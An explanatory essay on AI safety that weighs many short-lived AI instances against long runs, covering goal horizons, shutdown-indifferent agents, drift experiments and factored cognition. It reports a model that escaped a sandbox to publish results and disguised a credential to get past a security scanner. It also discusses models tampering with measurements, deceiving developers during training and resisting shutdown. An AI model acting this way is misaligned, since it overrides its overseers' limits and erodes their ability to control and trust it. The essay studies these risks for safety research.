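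Suppose the company discovers some of these tricks a month later and trains the model not to repeat them. The model might learn not to tamper with the measurements, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that would be discovered within a month. In the second case, training on a short task has given the model a longer-term goal. Selection can have the same effect. Imagine a hundred candidate models, of which ninety-five have goals for only the next hour and five have goals for the next several years. The ninety-five cheat whenever cheating helps them within the hour, while the five behave well because getting caught would hurt their chances of reaching those later goals. If the developer rejects every model found to have cheated, only the five with long-term goals remain.

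A company has good reasons to stop an AI's dishonesty early because, as with a dishonest accountant, the employer suffers much of the damage. Even a very capable system would find it hard to hide nearly all of its tricks, so some should come to light and alarm people. The pessimistic reply is that companies may settle for removing the visible problem. If an AI falsifies accounts, its developer can punish falsified accounts until they stop appearing, without finding out why the model produced them. Each developer's decision could make sense locally while the general danger grew, as happens when doctors prescribe too many antibiotics. How well market pressure works depends a lot on whether the companies that use such models bear the harm themselves or pass it on to everyone else.

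Starting with short tasks may also make the technical problem easier. Developers wouldn't have to remove long-term aims from an existing planner, which nobody knows how to do reliably, but only stop such aims from arising by accident. A goal horizon may also be easier to define and test than a good set of human values. Training over longer periods is expensive, since there are fewer examples and it is harder to tell which of many actions led to a success. The most economical training tasks might therefore stay much shorter than anything that would teach a model to plan a takeover. But if developers train on the longest tasks that work, the length will grow as methods improve. A safety programme would instead take a long task and try to do it with models trained only on shorter ones.

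It is unclear how far current models have aims beyond the task in front of them. A model that really liked completing tasks might ask for more work or steer its user into assigning some. Models don't generally do this, and they mostly seem to care about the instructions they have, which fits the hope that a new instance begins with no agenda. But people who tested OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that neither confusion nor simple obedience was enough to explain some of the models' misbehaviour, and that the explanation had to include preferences reaching past the current run. The two views can both be partly right, since a model could have no lasting agenda in most situations and show one in a few.

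Longer tasks could change this. To do a three-week project well, a model has to choose its actions on Monday partly for their effects the following Friday, and it would probably learn some general habits from that. Continual learning would also make it less useful to think of each instance as a fresh start.

Hubinger worries most about misaligned aims that come from training on long tasks. In early 2024, he gave a 20–25% chance that enough outcome-based training of this kind would lead to catastrophe. He gave 10–15% for training that brings out a bad character already latent in the model, and 5–10% for a model that is misaligned before such training starts. By late 2025, he had lowered the last estimate to 1–5%, but training on long tasks still worried him most.

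Karnofsky fears that training an AI for long-term work could lead it to deceive its developer patiently. An AI that could run a company for years would be very valuable, so developers have an incentive to train one. Training for that job rewards gathering resources and influence, which are useful for almost any long-term purpose. With enough of this training, he reasons, the model becomes a consistent agent with long-term goals of its own. If those goals differ from the developer's, it has a reason to behave well during training so that the developer doesn't change them. Further training on results then can't correct it, because its results are already good.

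In late 2025, Hubinger thought this had hardly happened yet, because developers did little training on long-term goals in the real world. He saw Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a small business, as a sign of where training was going. Developers could also train models on the kind of task it uses to evaluate them.

If he is right, the length of the training tasks matters more than the length of the runs an operator later allows. Training a model only on half-hour tasks would be more likely to make it myopic than limiting a model that plans a year ahead to half-hour runs, though the software example shows that short training tasks don't guarantee myopia.

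### Would an instance accept its own end?

A time limit works only if the instance doesn't prevent the shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so a sufficiently capable machine with almost any unfinished goal has a reason to disable its off switch. A short task reduces this problem because once the machine has delivered the coffee, staying on does nothing more for that goal. But an instance that is only halfway through its task when time is nearly up, or that has an aim beyond the task, might still have a reason to prolong its run.

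Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents not to care when they end. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. Such an agent can prefer a good half-hour run to a bad half-hour run, but it has no preference between a half-hour run and a two-hour run, however good or bad either is. By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

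One objection is that such an agent would decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that in practice an agent can only change the odds of ending at different times, and can't guarantee that a run will last exactly half an hour. He adds a condition that any competent agent should meet: it won't give up anything to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them. If you don't mind which flavour of ice cream you get from a spin of a wheel, you won't bribe the seller to tilt it. Likewise, the agent won't give up anything to make one run length more likely than another.

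Thornley illustrates this with an agent that wants only to make paperclips. It can either allow shutdown or give up one paperclip now to make a longer run more likely.

| Choice | If the run ends after one step | If the run ends after two steps | Average number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

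An ordinary agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip instead of none if the run is short, and three instead of two if the run is long, so it always allows shutdown, even though its creators completely failed to give it good aims.

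To train such an agent, the developer repeatedly lets it choose between runs of different lengths and reduces its reward if it keeps picking the same length. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose at random. Thornley and his co-authors found that this works well with simple learning agents, which is far from showing that it works with a large language model. His proof also assumes that resisting shutdown leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. That will often be true, since resistance takes effort, but an operator would have to consider whether there are exceptions.

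Thornley's proposal is attractive for short-lived instances because it doesn't require anyone to get the agent's other preferences right. But an agent that doesn't care how long it runs can still have long-term goals. The paperclip agent could accept that its run ends after half an hour and spend the last minute writing instructions that lead someone else to build a factory. Its run might be exactly as long whether or not it wrote them, and the factory would produce more paperclips. Thornley claims less than full corrigibility, which would also require an agent to accept modification and preserve safety measures in any new agents it creates.

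In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer suggests a more unusual idea, which is to make shutdown the AI's main goal. The AI could have a useful task as its second priority, to pursue if it can't get itself shut down. Alternatively, shutdown could be its only goal, and its operators would promise to shut it down if it does the task well. The operators would make the off switch hard to reach, but still easier than doing anything dangerous. An AI too weak to reach the switch would then do its task, while a dangerously capable one would use its abilities to switch itself off.

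Conitzer raises many of the objections himself. The AI might cause a disaster to end its own run, or create other AIs to make sure it stays off. It might waste time looking for the switch, although he thinks developers could make it sensible to give up soon. It could also acquire goals that nobody gave it, or have an ingrained habit of finishing every task before it stops. The work it leaves behind could be a trick to persuade people to start it again with fewer restrictions.

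With a half-hour timer, an instance that wants only to be shut down will get what it wants whether or not it does its task, so the operator can use shutdown as a reward only by offering it early for good work. The instance also has copies in the same position. Conitzer notes that, under some theories of rational choice, an AI that wants to be shut down might first help similar AIs do the same. Its help wouldn't cause the others to help it, but if they reason alike, its decision to help is evidence that they will help too. That could give an instance that cares only about its own shutdown a reason to act outside its task.

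## Do AI systems drift when they run for a long time?

Some AI systems get worse as a run goes on, mainly because they make more mistakes. The evidence that they adopt new goals is weaker, and much of it comes from older models that did worse than newer ones. The experiments are also short compared with the work developers now want done. Most last ten to a hundred steps, whereas OpenAI describes models that may act on their own for days or even weeks.

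Short runs make drift less likely only if the risk of drift per step rises as a run goes on.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The clearest measurement of drift comes from a simple addition task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if an earlier mistake had made that total wrong.

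If a model gets every step right with the same probability p, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistakes is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

A model that is right 99% of the time should manage about 69 steps before its chance of a flawless run falls to 50%, and one that is right 99.9% of the time should manage about 693. The real models did worse than their first answers suggested because their accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of a flawless run dropped below 50% within 15 turns.

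To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to vary how many of the model's past answers were wrong. When the record was fully correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not their main problem. But they got worse as the record contained more wrong answers, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Making the models bigger did not solve it. The researchers suspect that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a page of bad sums makes another bad sum more likely.

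Letting the models reason before each answer did solve the problem. Qwen3 models trained to do this were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Many leading models now reason this way, so the original finding probably doesn't apply to them on a task this simple.

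Self-conditioning, in which an agent repeats or builds on its own mistakes, may be harder to prevent in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They found something similar to self-conditioning in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (a set of questions for AI assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household chores). In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers acknowledge that judging which steps were correct in these tasks is subjective. They also looked only at failures, so the percentages don't show how often long runs go wrong in this way.

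### Damage that builds up in a document

Errors can also accumulate outside the model's context, as they did in the document-editing experiment by Laban and colleagues, where every interaction was a new session. The three best models lost 25% of the content on average, and their scores show how the damage built up. A score of 100 means the document still matches the original, and a "big loss" is a drop of at least ten points in one pair of edits.

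| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 10 | Score after 20 | Runs with at least one big loss by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |

The damage did not speed up. If GPT 5.4 had kept losing content at the rate of its first pair of edits, its score after twenty interactions would have been about 56, but it was 71.5. Over a hundred interactions, it continued to lose content, but more slowly, and ended just below 60. This is roughly what one would expect if every new session is equally likely to make an error. It isn't proof, because the average would also level off if some documents were easy to damage and others were almost never damaged.

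A few large failures caused about 80% of the total damage, and between them the models often returned a nearly perfect document. This should help somewhat when an orchestrator checks each piece of work, since one large loss should be easier to notice than many small ones. But the best models mostly introduced errors into content rather than deleting it, and those errors are harder to spot than missing content.

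After twenty interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9 with documents of 10,000 tokens. This result favours dividing work into small pieces. However, splitting, merging and reclassifying material were among the hardest edits, and a system of many short-lived instances has to do a lot of splitting and merging.

These results are for models available in March 2026, and newer models may already do better. Laban and colleagues note that the score after twenty interactions rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released sixteen months later. Results also depend on the type of work. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models could complete all twenty interactions with almost no damage.

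### Forgotten instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, which is the most direct report of such forgetting. A model trained specifically to remember instructions stayed within them for longer. OpenAI gave no figures, so we cannot tell how quickly the forgetting set in or how much of it the training removed. Still, the report suggests that long runs can cause forgetting and that developers can reduce it without shortening the run.

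An agent may not drift just because its instructions are far back in the context. Arike and colleagues tested this in their simulated investment fund by replacing the middle of a run with one long message that repeated a single token. The instructions were then as far back as in a real run, but nothing had happened in between. With one partial exception, all four models drifted much less than after a real run of the same length. The content of the context therefore seems to matter more than its length, at least up to the tens of thousands of tokens tested.

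Unclear instructions cause some apparent forgetting. When Menon and colleagues reused the investment fund, they found agents that talked as if they were following the right goal but still held some of the wrong stocks. The original instructions had not made clear that the agent should use its whole budget, including money already invested in stocks. Once the researchers spelled this out, GPT-5-mini, which had struggled to follow its goal perfectly, did so consistently. Most of the other models improved only slightly or not at all, so unclear wording explains only part of the drift in this environment.

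### Changed aims

In the investment fund, the researchers measure changes in an agent's aims by comparing the stocks it chooses under outside pressure with those it chooses in a run without pressure. If it puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and found large drift when news stories and emails pressed profit-seeking agents to cut emissions, with final drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, had the highest scores. But drift fell sharply in every model when the instructions added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal". The emails also worked better when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness than when they made blunt demands. The high scores could partly reflect a reasonable response to vague instructions,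 since a human fund manager with a one-line job description might also listen to the fund's stakeholders.

Agents found it harder to return to cutting emissions after a temporary phase of pursuing profit, and most did worse the longer that phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. When asked for its goal at the end of a run that also included pressure from emails, it usually gave one that didn't match its instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better. In 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, it never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, although it occasionally failed to sell some of the old ones.

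Arike and colleagues suspected that the weaker agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. To test this, they replaced everything the agent had done in the profit phase with meaningless strings of characters. An agent that simply copied what it saw would produce more nonsense and fail to trade at all. Agents did get worse as the number of nonsense examples grew, and those that had drifted most in the original test tended to do worst. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers treat the result as only suggestive. If they are right, much of what they measured was a habit rather than a change in aims, and habits of this kind disappear when the context is cleared.

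Many of these results no longer hold for newer models, which kept to their goal through Menon and colleagues' thirty steps of pressure. In the test with a temporary goal, the newer models consistently identified when to switch, and most drifted little afterwards. The main exceptions, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble following it.

Menon and colleagues also tested the opposite problem, an agent that keeps its old goal when it should change. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its instructions to call for low emissions, without announcing the change in a message. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually adopted the new goal. An agent that holds firmly to its goal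 is less likely to drift, but it may also be harder to correct. A fresh instance wouldn't have the 15 steps of profit-seeking in its context, so it would have much less context favoring the old goal.

A short test of obedience would not have identified the models that drifted, so developers probably have to test agents late in a run to learn how they behave there. In ten-step runs, Menon and colleagues gave agents one goal in the main instructions and the opposite goal in a message from the user. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the main instructions every time. Qwen3-235B came next, yet it was one of the models that later adopted another agent's bad goal. The Gemini models did poorly on the obedience test but held up better than Qwen3-235B in several longer tests.

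An agent's character can also shift without any change in its assigned goal. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the numbers a model computes as it processes text that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. Deliberate prompting can push a model away from that role, but it can also drift away in some ordinary conversations. The paper calls the model's position "somewhat fragile". This is evidence of a change inside the model, which the investment fund cannot provide. But a model that has slipped out of its usual character hasn't necessarily gained a new aim, and since only certain kinds of conversation have this effect, length can't be the whole explanation.

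### Did long runs cause OpenAI's problems?

OpenAI's July 2026 report describes agents doing real work over much longer periods than the experiments cover. The report is about an internal model that OpenAI built to work alone for a very long time. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

In one of the incidents behind the pause in access, OpenAI had asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its working environment was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

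In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it had been given. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential to get past the scanner. It described this openly in both its comments to the user and its reasoning.

In the GitHub case, the model might have forgotten an instruction, or it might have seen two conflicting instructions and chosen the wrong one. Forgetting can't explain the credential case, because the model knew about the obstacle and deliberately worked around it. Neither case has to involve a new aim. The model was apparently still trying to do what its user had asked, but it treated the restrictions as obstacles. It may have been ready to do that from the start, in which case a restart wouldn't have helped.

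The long run gave the model the opportunity to break the rules. A half-hour limit would have stopped the hour-long search for a weakness halfway through, although the next instance could have finished it if the first had left notes on what it had tried. It is much less clear that the long run made the model more willing to break the rules. Comparing it with earlier models doesn't settle this, because its training also differed from theirs. We would need to know whether the same model breaks rules more often in its thirtieth hour than in its first, and OpenAI did not publish that breakdown. Its finding about forgotten instructions remains the best evidence in the report that length itself does harm.

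OpenAI kept the long runs, but trained the model to remember its instructions and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can stop it. The company was worried that each step could look acceptable even when the sequence as a whole was not. It then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems a little generous, because one of the misses was a command that could have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. But OpenAI said it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access.

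### Are long runs dangerous or just incoherent?

Long runs may mostly make models erratic. An erratic agent might delete a database, but it wouldn't spend weeks secretly preparing to do so. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) argues that failures on hard tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Their method is to give a model the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and split its error into two parts:

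error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. If the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A and the model always picks B, its error is all bias. If it picks B, C and D at random, much of the error is variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

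They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The more a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when they compared attempts at the same question, variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, though both halves were about equally accurate.

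Another of their results suggests that length itself does not cause incoherence. When they gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, all but Sonnet 4 became slightly more coherent. A model that happens to reason for an unusually long time may do so because it has already made a mistake. If so, cutting off the run early would save time but would not prevent the mistake.

Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when the model's behaviour becomes less erratic overall. Suppose an old model's error is 40 units, 30 from bias and 10 from variance, and a new model's error is 10 units, 4 from bias and 6 from variance. The new model has less bias and less variance, but its error-incoherence is 60%, compared with 25% for the old model.

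RobertM (2026) criticizes this gap between the measure and the ordinary meaning of the word in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He also argues that the experiments can't support conclusions about how hard it will be to align future systems, and couldn't have done so even if the results had been the opposite. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that a plausible explanation unrelated to the models would fit the results just as well. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* is more sympathetic. It accepts the basic observation but argues that the single number combines at least three kinds of failure, which have different causes and need different fixes.

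The method's biggest limitation for studying drift is that it compares separate attempts and doesn't follow one agent through a long run. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, a model that deliberately sabotages one attempt in twenty and does the other nineteen perfectly has a total error of 0.05. Variance accounts for 0.0475 of that, so the model's error-incoherence is 95%, although the sabotage could be perfectly coherent. The method would also record incoherence if long runs sometimes led an agent to adopt a new aim that was different each time.

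Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they needed tasks with a clear right answer, and they believe the training goals for these tasks were sound. They expect bias to matter more when a developer rewards the wrong thing. Their results make it more plausible that many failures are accidents, but provide little reassurance about an agent whose training rewarded deception.

Where failures are random, many short runs can help because an operator can repeat a task and compare the answers. When the researchers averaged the answers of several o4-mini attempts, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias didn't change. In the bee report, four instances could recalculate the death rates separately, and the orchestrator could look into any disagreement. Repeating a task can't undo an email that an instance has already sent, though, and comparing answers can't catch a mistake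 that all four instances make because they share the same weights.

### One long run or many fresh starts?

The most direct test of the strategy would give the same long task both to one continuous agent and to a series of fresh instances that pass on notes. None of these experiments does this, though a few come close.

In the adding task, Sinha and colleagues limited the context of Gemma3-12B, a fairly small model, to its most recent turns, which removed its older mistakes from view. The fewer turns it could see, the longer it kept adding correctly. Asking models to check their earlier work was less successful. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checking filled up their context, and their accuracy collapsed sooner than it did without checking.

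Arike and colleagues swapped the agents' histories, so that each model continued a run the other had started. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's run. Claude sometimes bought the wrong stocks when it continued GPT-4o mini's run, which it had never done in its own runs of that length. Most of the differences between individual results were not statistically significant. But together with the later finding that newer models can inherit a bad goal, these results suggest that what an agent reads about its past matters at least as much as how long it has been running.

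The document-editing experiment also contains a small clue. Laban and colleagues let four GPT models edit the files with tools, which turned each reply into a short run of about eight to twelve tool calls. After twenty interactions, the models scored six points lower on average with tools than without them, and GPT 5.4 scored three points lower. The longer sessions may have hurt because the models had more text to read, but the tools were basic, and better ones might have reversed the result.

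The adding task is unusually easy for an agent with a short memory, since it needs only the latest total to continue. Someone taking over the bee report in its thirtieth hour would also need to know which studies were unreliable, which explanations had already failed and why the draft is structured as it is. A fresh start removes the old mistakes, but it can also lose that knowledge.

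## Which tasks can be cut into self-contained pieces?

Replacing one long AI run with a series of fresh ones assumes that the work can be split into self-contained pieces. The weak form of this assumption is that many useful tasks can be split into short pieces, each done by a separate worker who doesn't see the rest, and that the combined result is about as good as one long-running worker's without using too many resources. The strong form is that this is true of every task a capable thinker could do given enough time.

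Assembly lines and large companies are good evidence for the weak form. But a company's employees usually know what the company makes, stay for years and can ask colleagues questions. Factored cognition requires far more isolation. Someone solving one piece of a physics problem might not know that it has anything to do with physics.

One version of the strong form is trivially true. Any computer program is a long list of tiny steps, and a clerk who understood none of it could carry out one step, write the result on a notepad and pass the pad on. With enough clerks, an operator could reproduce a model's forty-hour run exactly, including any drift, and nobody reading a single page of the pad would see what the model was doing. The version that matters for safety therefore also requires each piece to make sense to whoever does it or checks it.

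Some supporters argue for the strong form with a chain of guesses about Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. They suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that someone 20 points lower needs a century to make each year of that progress. Going down three such steps, a person with an IQ of 120 would need

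2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

Even if every guess is right, this describes one person who remembers the previous century. That is very different from two billion years of work by people who each have ten minutes, and nobody could pay for it.

The safety strategy requires something between the two forms. Tasks that nobody needs AI for don't have to be divisible, but if the job is to make a more capable model safe, every essential part of that job must be. A single part that can't be divided could hold up the rest. The operator could allow a longer run for that part alone, which would weaken the protection there but keep it for the rest of the work.

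### What a split needs

The orchestrator must be able to describe each piece briefly, and the worker must be able to return what matters in a short answer. An hour spent thinking about a chess position produces dozens of half-formed ideas about possible moves, most of them hard to write down. The narrower question of whether one bishop move is any good may have a short answer, such as "it loses the queen", which the player can use without knowing how the worker found it. Large software projects depend on the same thing. If a program of 900,000 lines divides into three equal parts, each team can ignore most of the other 600,000 lines as long as it has a short description of how the parts connect.

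A task can be split up even if its pieces return long answers. Two workers can each convert half of a huge file and return thousands of lines, because a simple program can join the halves. A better test than answer length is the total work of writing the instructions, doing the pieces and combining them, including any work that several people repeat. For example, a pizza chain that wants an ordering app can give the iPhone and Android versions to separate teams, but if the teams never speak, the Android team has to repeat the other team's design work.

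Someone also has to decide how to split the task, and this may be the hardest requirement to meet. People often can't see how to divide a topic until they have thought about it for a long time. The company with the large program won't know at the start that it needs 900,000 lines, or where the three parts should meet. An orchestrator might need the long experience that the time limit prevents.

### Two hundred references and one proof

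Checking references is nearly ideal work for short-lived instances. If the report on pesticides and bees cites 200 papers, the orchestrator can give each worker one sentence from the report and the paper it cites. The worker says whether the paper supports the sentence and copies out the relevant passage. At ten minutes each, the checks take a little over 33 hours of machine time, but they can all run at once. Every worker gets the same instructions, the results form a list, and a mistake about one paper doesn't affect the other checks.

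Even here, splitting up the work can hide an error. Two of the papers might describe the same beehives, and the report would then count one experiment twice because no worker sees both papers. Comparing every pair would take 19,900 more checks. Having each worker note the location and dates of the experiment, then sorting the list, would take much less work, but someone has to foresee the problem before the workers start.

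Finding the idea for a proof can be much harder to split. In an old puzzle, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares if each covers two neighbouring squares. The obvious way to split this is by cases: one worker assumes that the first domino is horizontal, another that it is vertical, and each case divides again. This would eventually give the right answer, but only after an enormous number of cases. A much shorter proof uses the colours of the squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover the board.

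None of the cases contains that idea. Once somebody has it, the proof splits easily, because separate workers can count the colours and check what a domino covers. The orchestrator could instead have asked workers to suggest approaches and then given each suggestion to someone else. One of them might well think of the colours within ten minutes, because the puzzle is small enough for one person to think about all at once.

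Research can require facts that take a long time to absorb. If the idea for a proof depends on seeing how five particular facts out of fifty fit together, there are 2,118,760 possible sets of five, and examining each for ten minutes would take about 40 years. A mathematician who knows all fifty doesn't check the sets one by one. A short-lived worker could read all fifty facts too, since they would fit on a few pages. The difficulty is greatest when each fact took weeks to understand and the written version leaves out most of that understanding.

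### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a programming relay to test how well people could take over unfinished work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing code. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and begin the code, and then a new player took over both. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer.

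The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved only four. One of the players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. In the relay, players spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, but the time was spread unevenly, and only 25 problems had more than five players. Ought concluded that the relay was probably less efficient than working alone for inexperienced players, though it had not rigorously compared the two.

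Catching up used much of the time. One player sometimes found a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases needed the full ten minutes just to read the problem and what others had tried. If a job needs W minutes of real work, each turn lasts T minutes and each player spends r minutes catching up, the number of turns is

W / (T − r).

If players work in ten-minute turns, an hour of work takes eight turns when catching up takes two minutes per turn, and thirty when it takes eight. If catching up takes all ten minutes, they never finish. With half-hour turns and eight minutes of catching up, three turns are enough. Real relays can be worse, because the notes grow as more people add to them.

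The longest chain had 41 players and failed partly because of one wrong line of code. The error survived to the last player because nobody could understand such a large program and find the bug in ten minutes. The relay worked better when earlier players had left a self-contained job. In one problem, the next player only had to write a fast test for prime numbers, which could be done in ten minutes without understanding anything else. Players also learned to mark which notes others should read, and some spent their turns tidying the document, so experienced teams might do much better.

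### Judging an argument from fragments

Work can also be split among people who each see only their own piece. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether such people could judge claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations to undermine each step. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

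The researchers collected 2,722 judgments and compared three versions. The last one has slightly fewer claims because two lacked enough judgments.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps with smaller claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

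These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rules for combining the judgments after seeing the data, looking for settings that let few false claims through. In the last version, the best rule was to follow almost the most sceptical judge at each step. Under another rule, accuracy was only 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same evidence and tended to believe what they read, giving most of the false claims an average probability above 50%. Smaller steps weren't clearly better than just showing judges the quotations.

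The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In one case, an expert defended the false claim that a film was about a group of high-school activists by quoting places where the review called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, which was clear from the whole review because it mentioned, for example, that one of them had graduated from college. But the clues were scattered, and the second expert had only 200 characters for a reply. Another review described a character's bad day in a way that made the film sound good, although no single sentence praised it. The evidence was in the reviews, but it was lost when the text was cut up.

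Judges also missed gaps in arguments. One argument said that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world. The smaller claims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. Ought proposed letting experts explain their objections, but hadn't yet tried it.

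The experiment didn't test the hardest part of factored cognition, because an Ought employee who had read the entire review chose the claim and designed the split. The employee had instructions to pick claims that suited the method. Without such help, isolated workers might have done considerably worse.

### When more workers help

Breaking up routine work can improve it. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues compared whole arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks with sets of very small ones. The small tasks took longer overall but produced better results, and people had a better experience, which may also hold up better under interruptions. For example, it may be hard to rank a large set of photographs but easy to decide which of two is better. However, a standard method for sorting 100 photographs may need up to 573 such comparisons. Somebody had already worked out how to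 split all three kinds of task, so the experiment is evidence for the weak form of the assumption but doesn't test the strong one.

Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *The Task Space*, to find out when groups do better than individuals. They had 1,231 people do tasks alone or in groups of three or six. There were 20 kinds of task, each at three levels of difficulty. They compared each group with the same number of people who had worked alone. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat the best of them in only five.

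The researchers then looked for task features that predict how well groups do. Groups did better when a task had parts that people could work on separately, but whether people could show that an answer was correct was about four times as important for predicting when a group would beat its best individual. Groups did well at making words from a set of letters, since anyone can check whether a word exists. They had no advantage over the best individual at writing advertisements, where it is hard to tell which headline people will click on. These patterns come from a fairly small set of tasks, and the researchers didn't vary one feature at a time.

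If the pattern also holds for isolated workers, an orchestrator should be able to combine recalculated death rates more easily than opinions about whether the evidence justifies a ban. But the groups in this study could talk throughout, so their success doesn't show that isolated workers would succeed too. Isolation may even help with some kinds of work. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working separately produced more ideas in total than people working in a group.

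### Knowing when to speak up

One objection to factored cognition compares understanding to attending a meeting. You may sit silently for an hour, then speak up when a colleague suggests something you tried last week without success. On this view, much of what a person knows works the same way. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because the exceptions, such as differences in how the two systems write file names, come to mind when they matter. A factored worker submits its report and leaves, so it can't contribute what it knows if that becomes relevant later.

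In the bee report, an instance might read that one beekeeper had treated the hives for mites, but leave this out of its page of notes because the question was about pesticides. Twenty hours later, another instance might find that the same treatment can kill bees. A single long-running instance might connect the two facts, but here the first instance has ended and the second doesn't know that the hives were treated.

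One reply is to use better pointers, the labels that let a worker open a stored text. A later instance could then search the full studies for mite treatments, which works well if it suspects a connection. Otherwise, the orchestrator could send every new finding to copies that have each read one of the other pieces, and ask whether the finding matters to that piece. With eighty pieces, this takes 6,320 checks, or about 105 hours at a minute each, compared with forty hours for the original work. Sorting the findings by topic first could save much of this time, but the sorter would have to recognise which topics are related.

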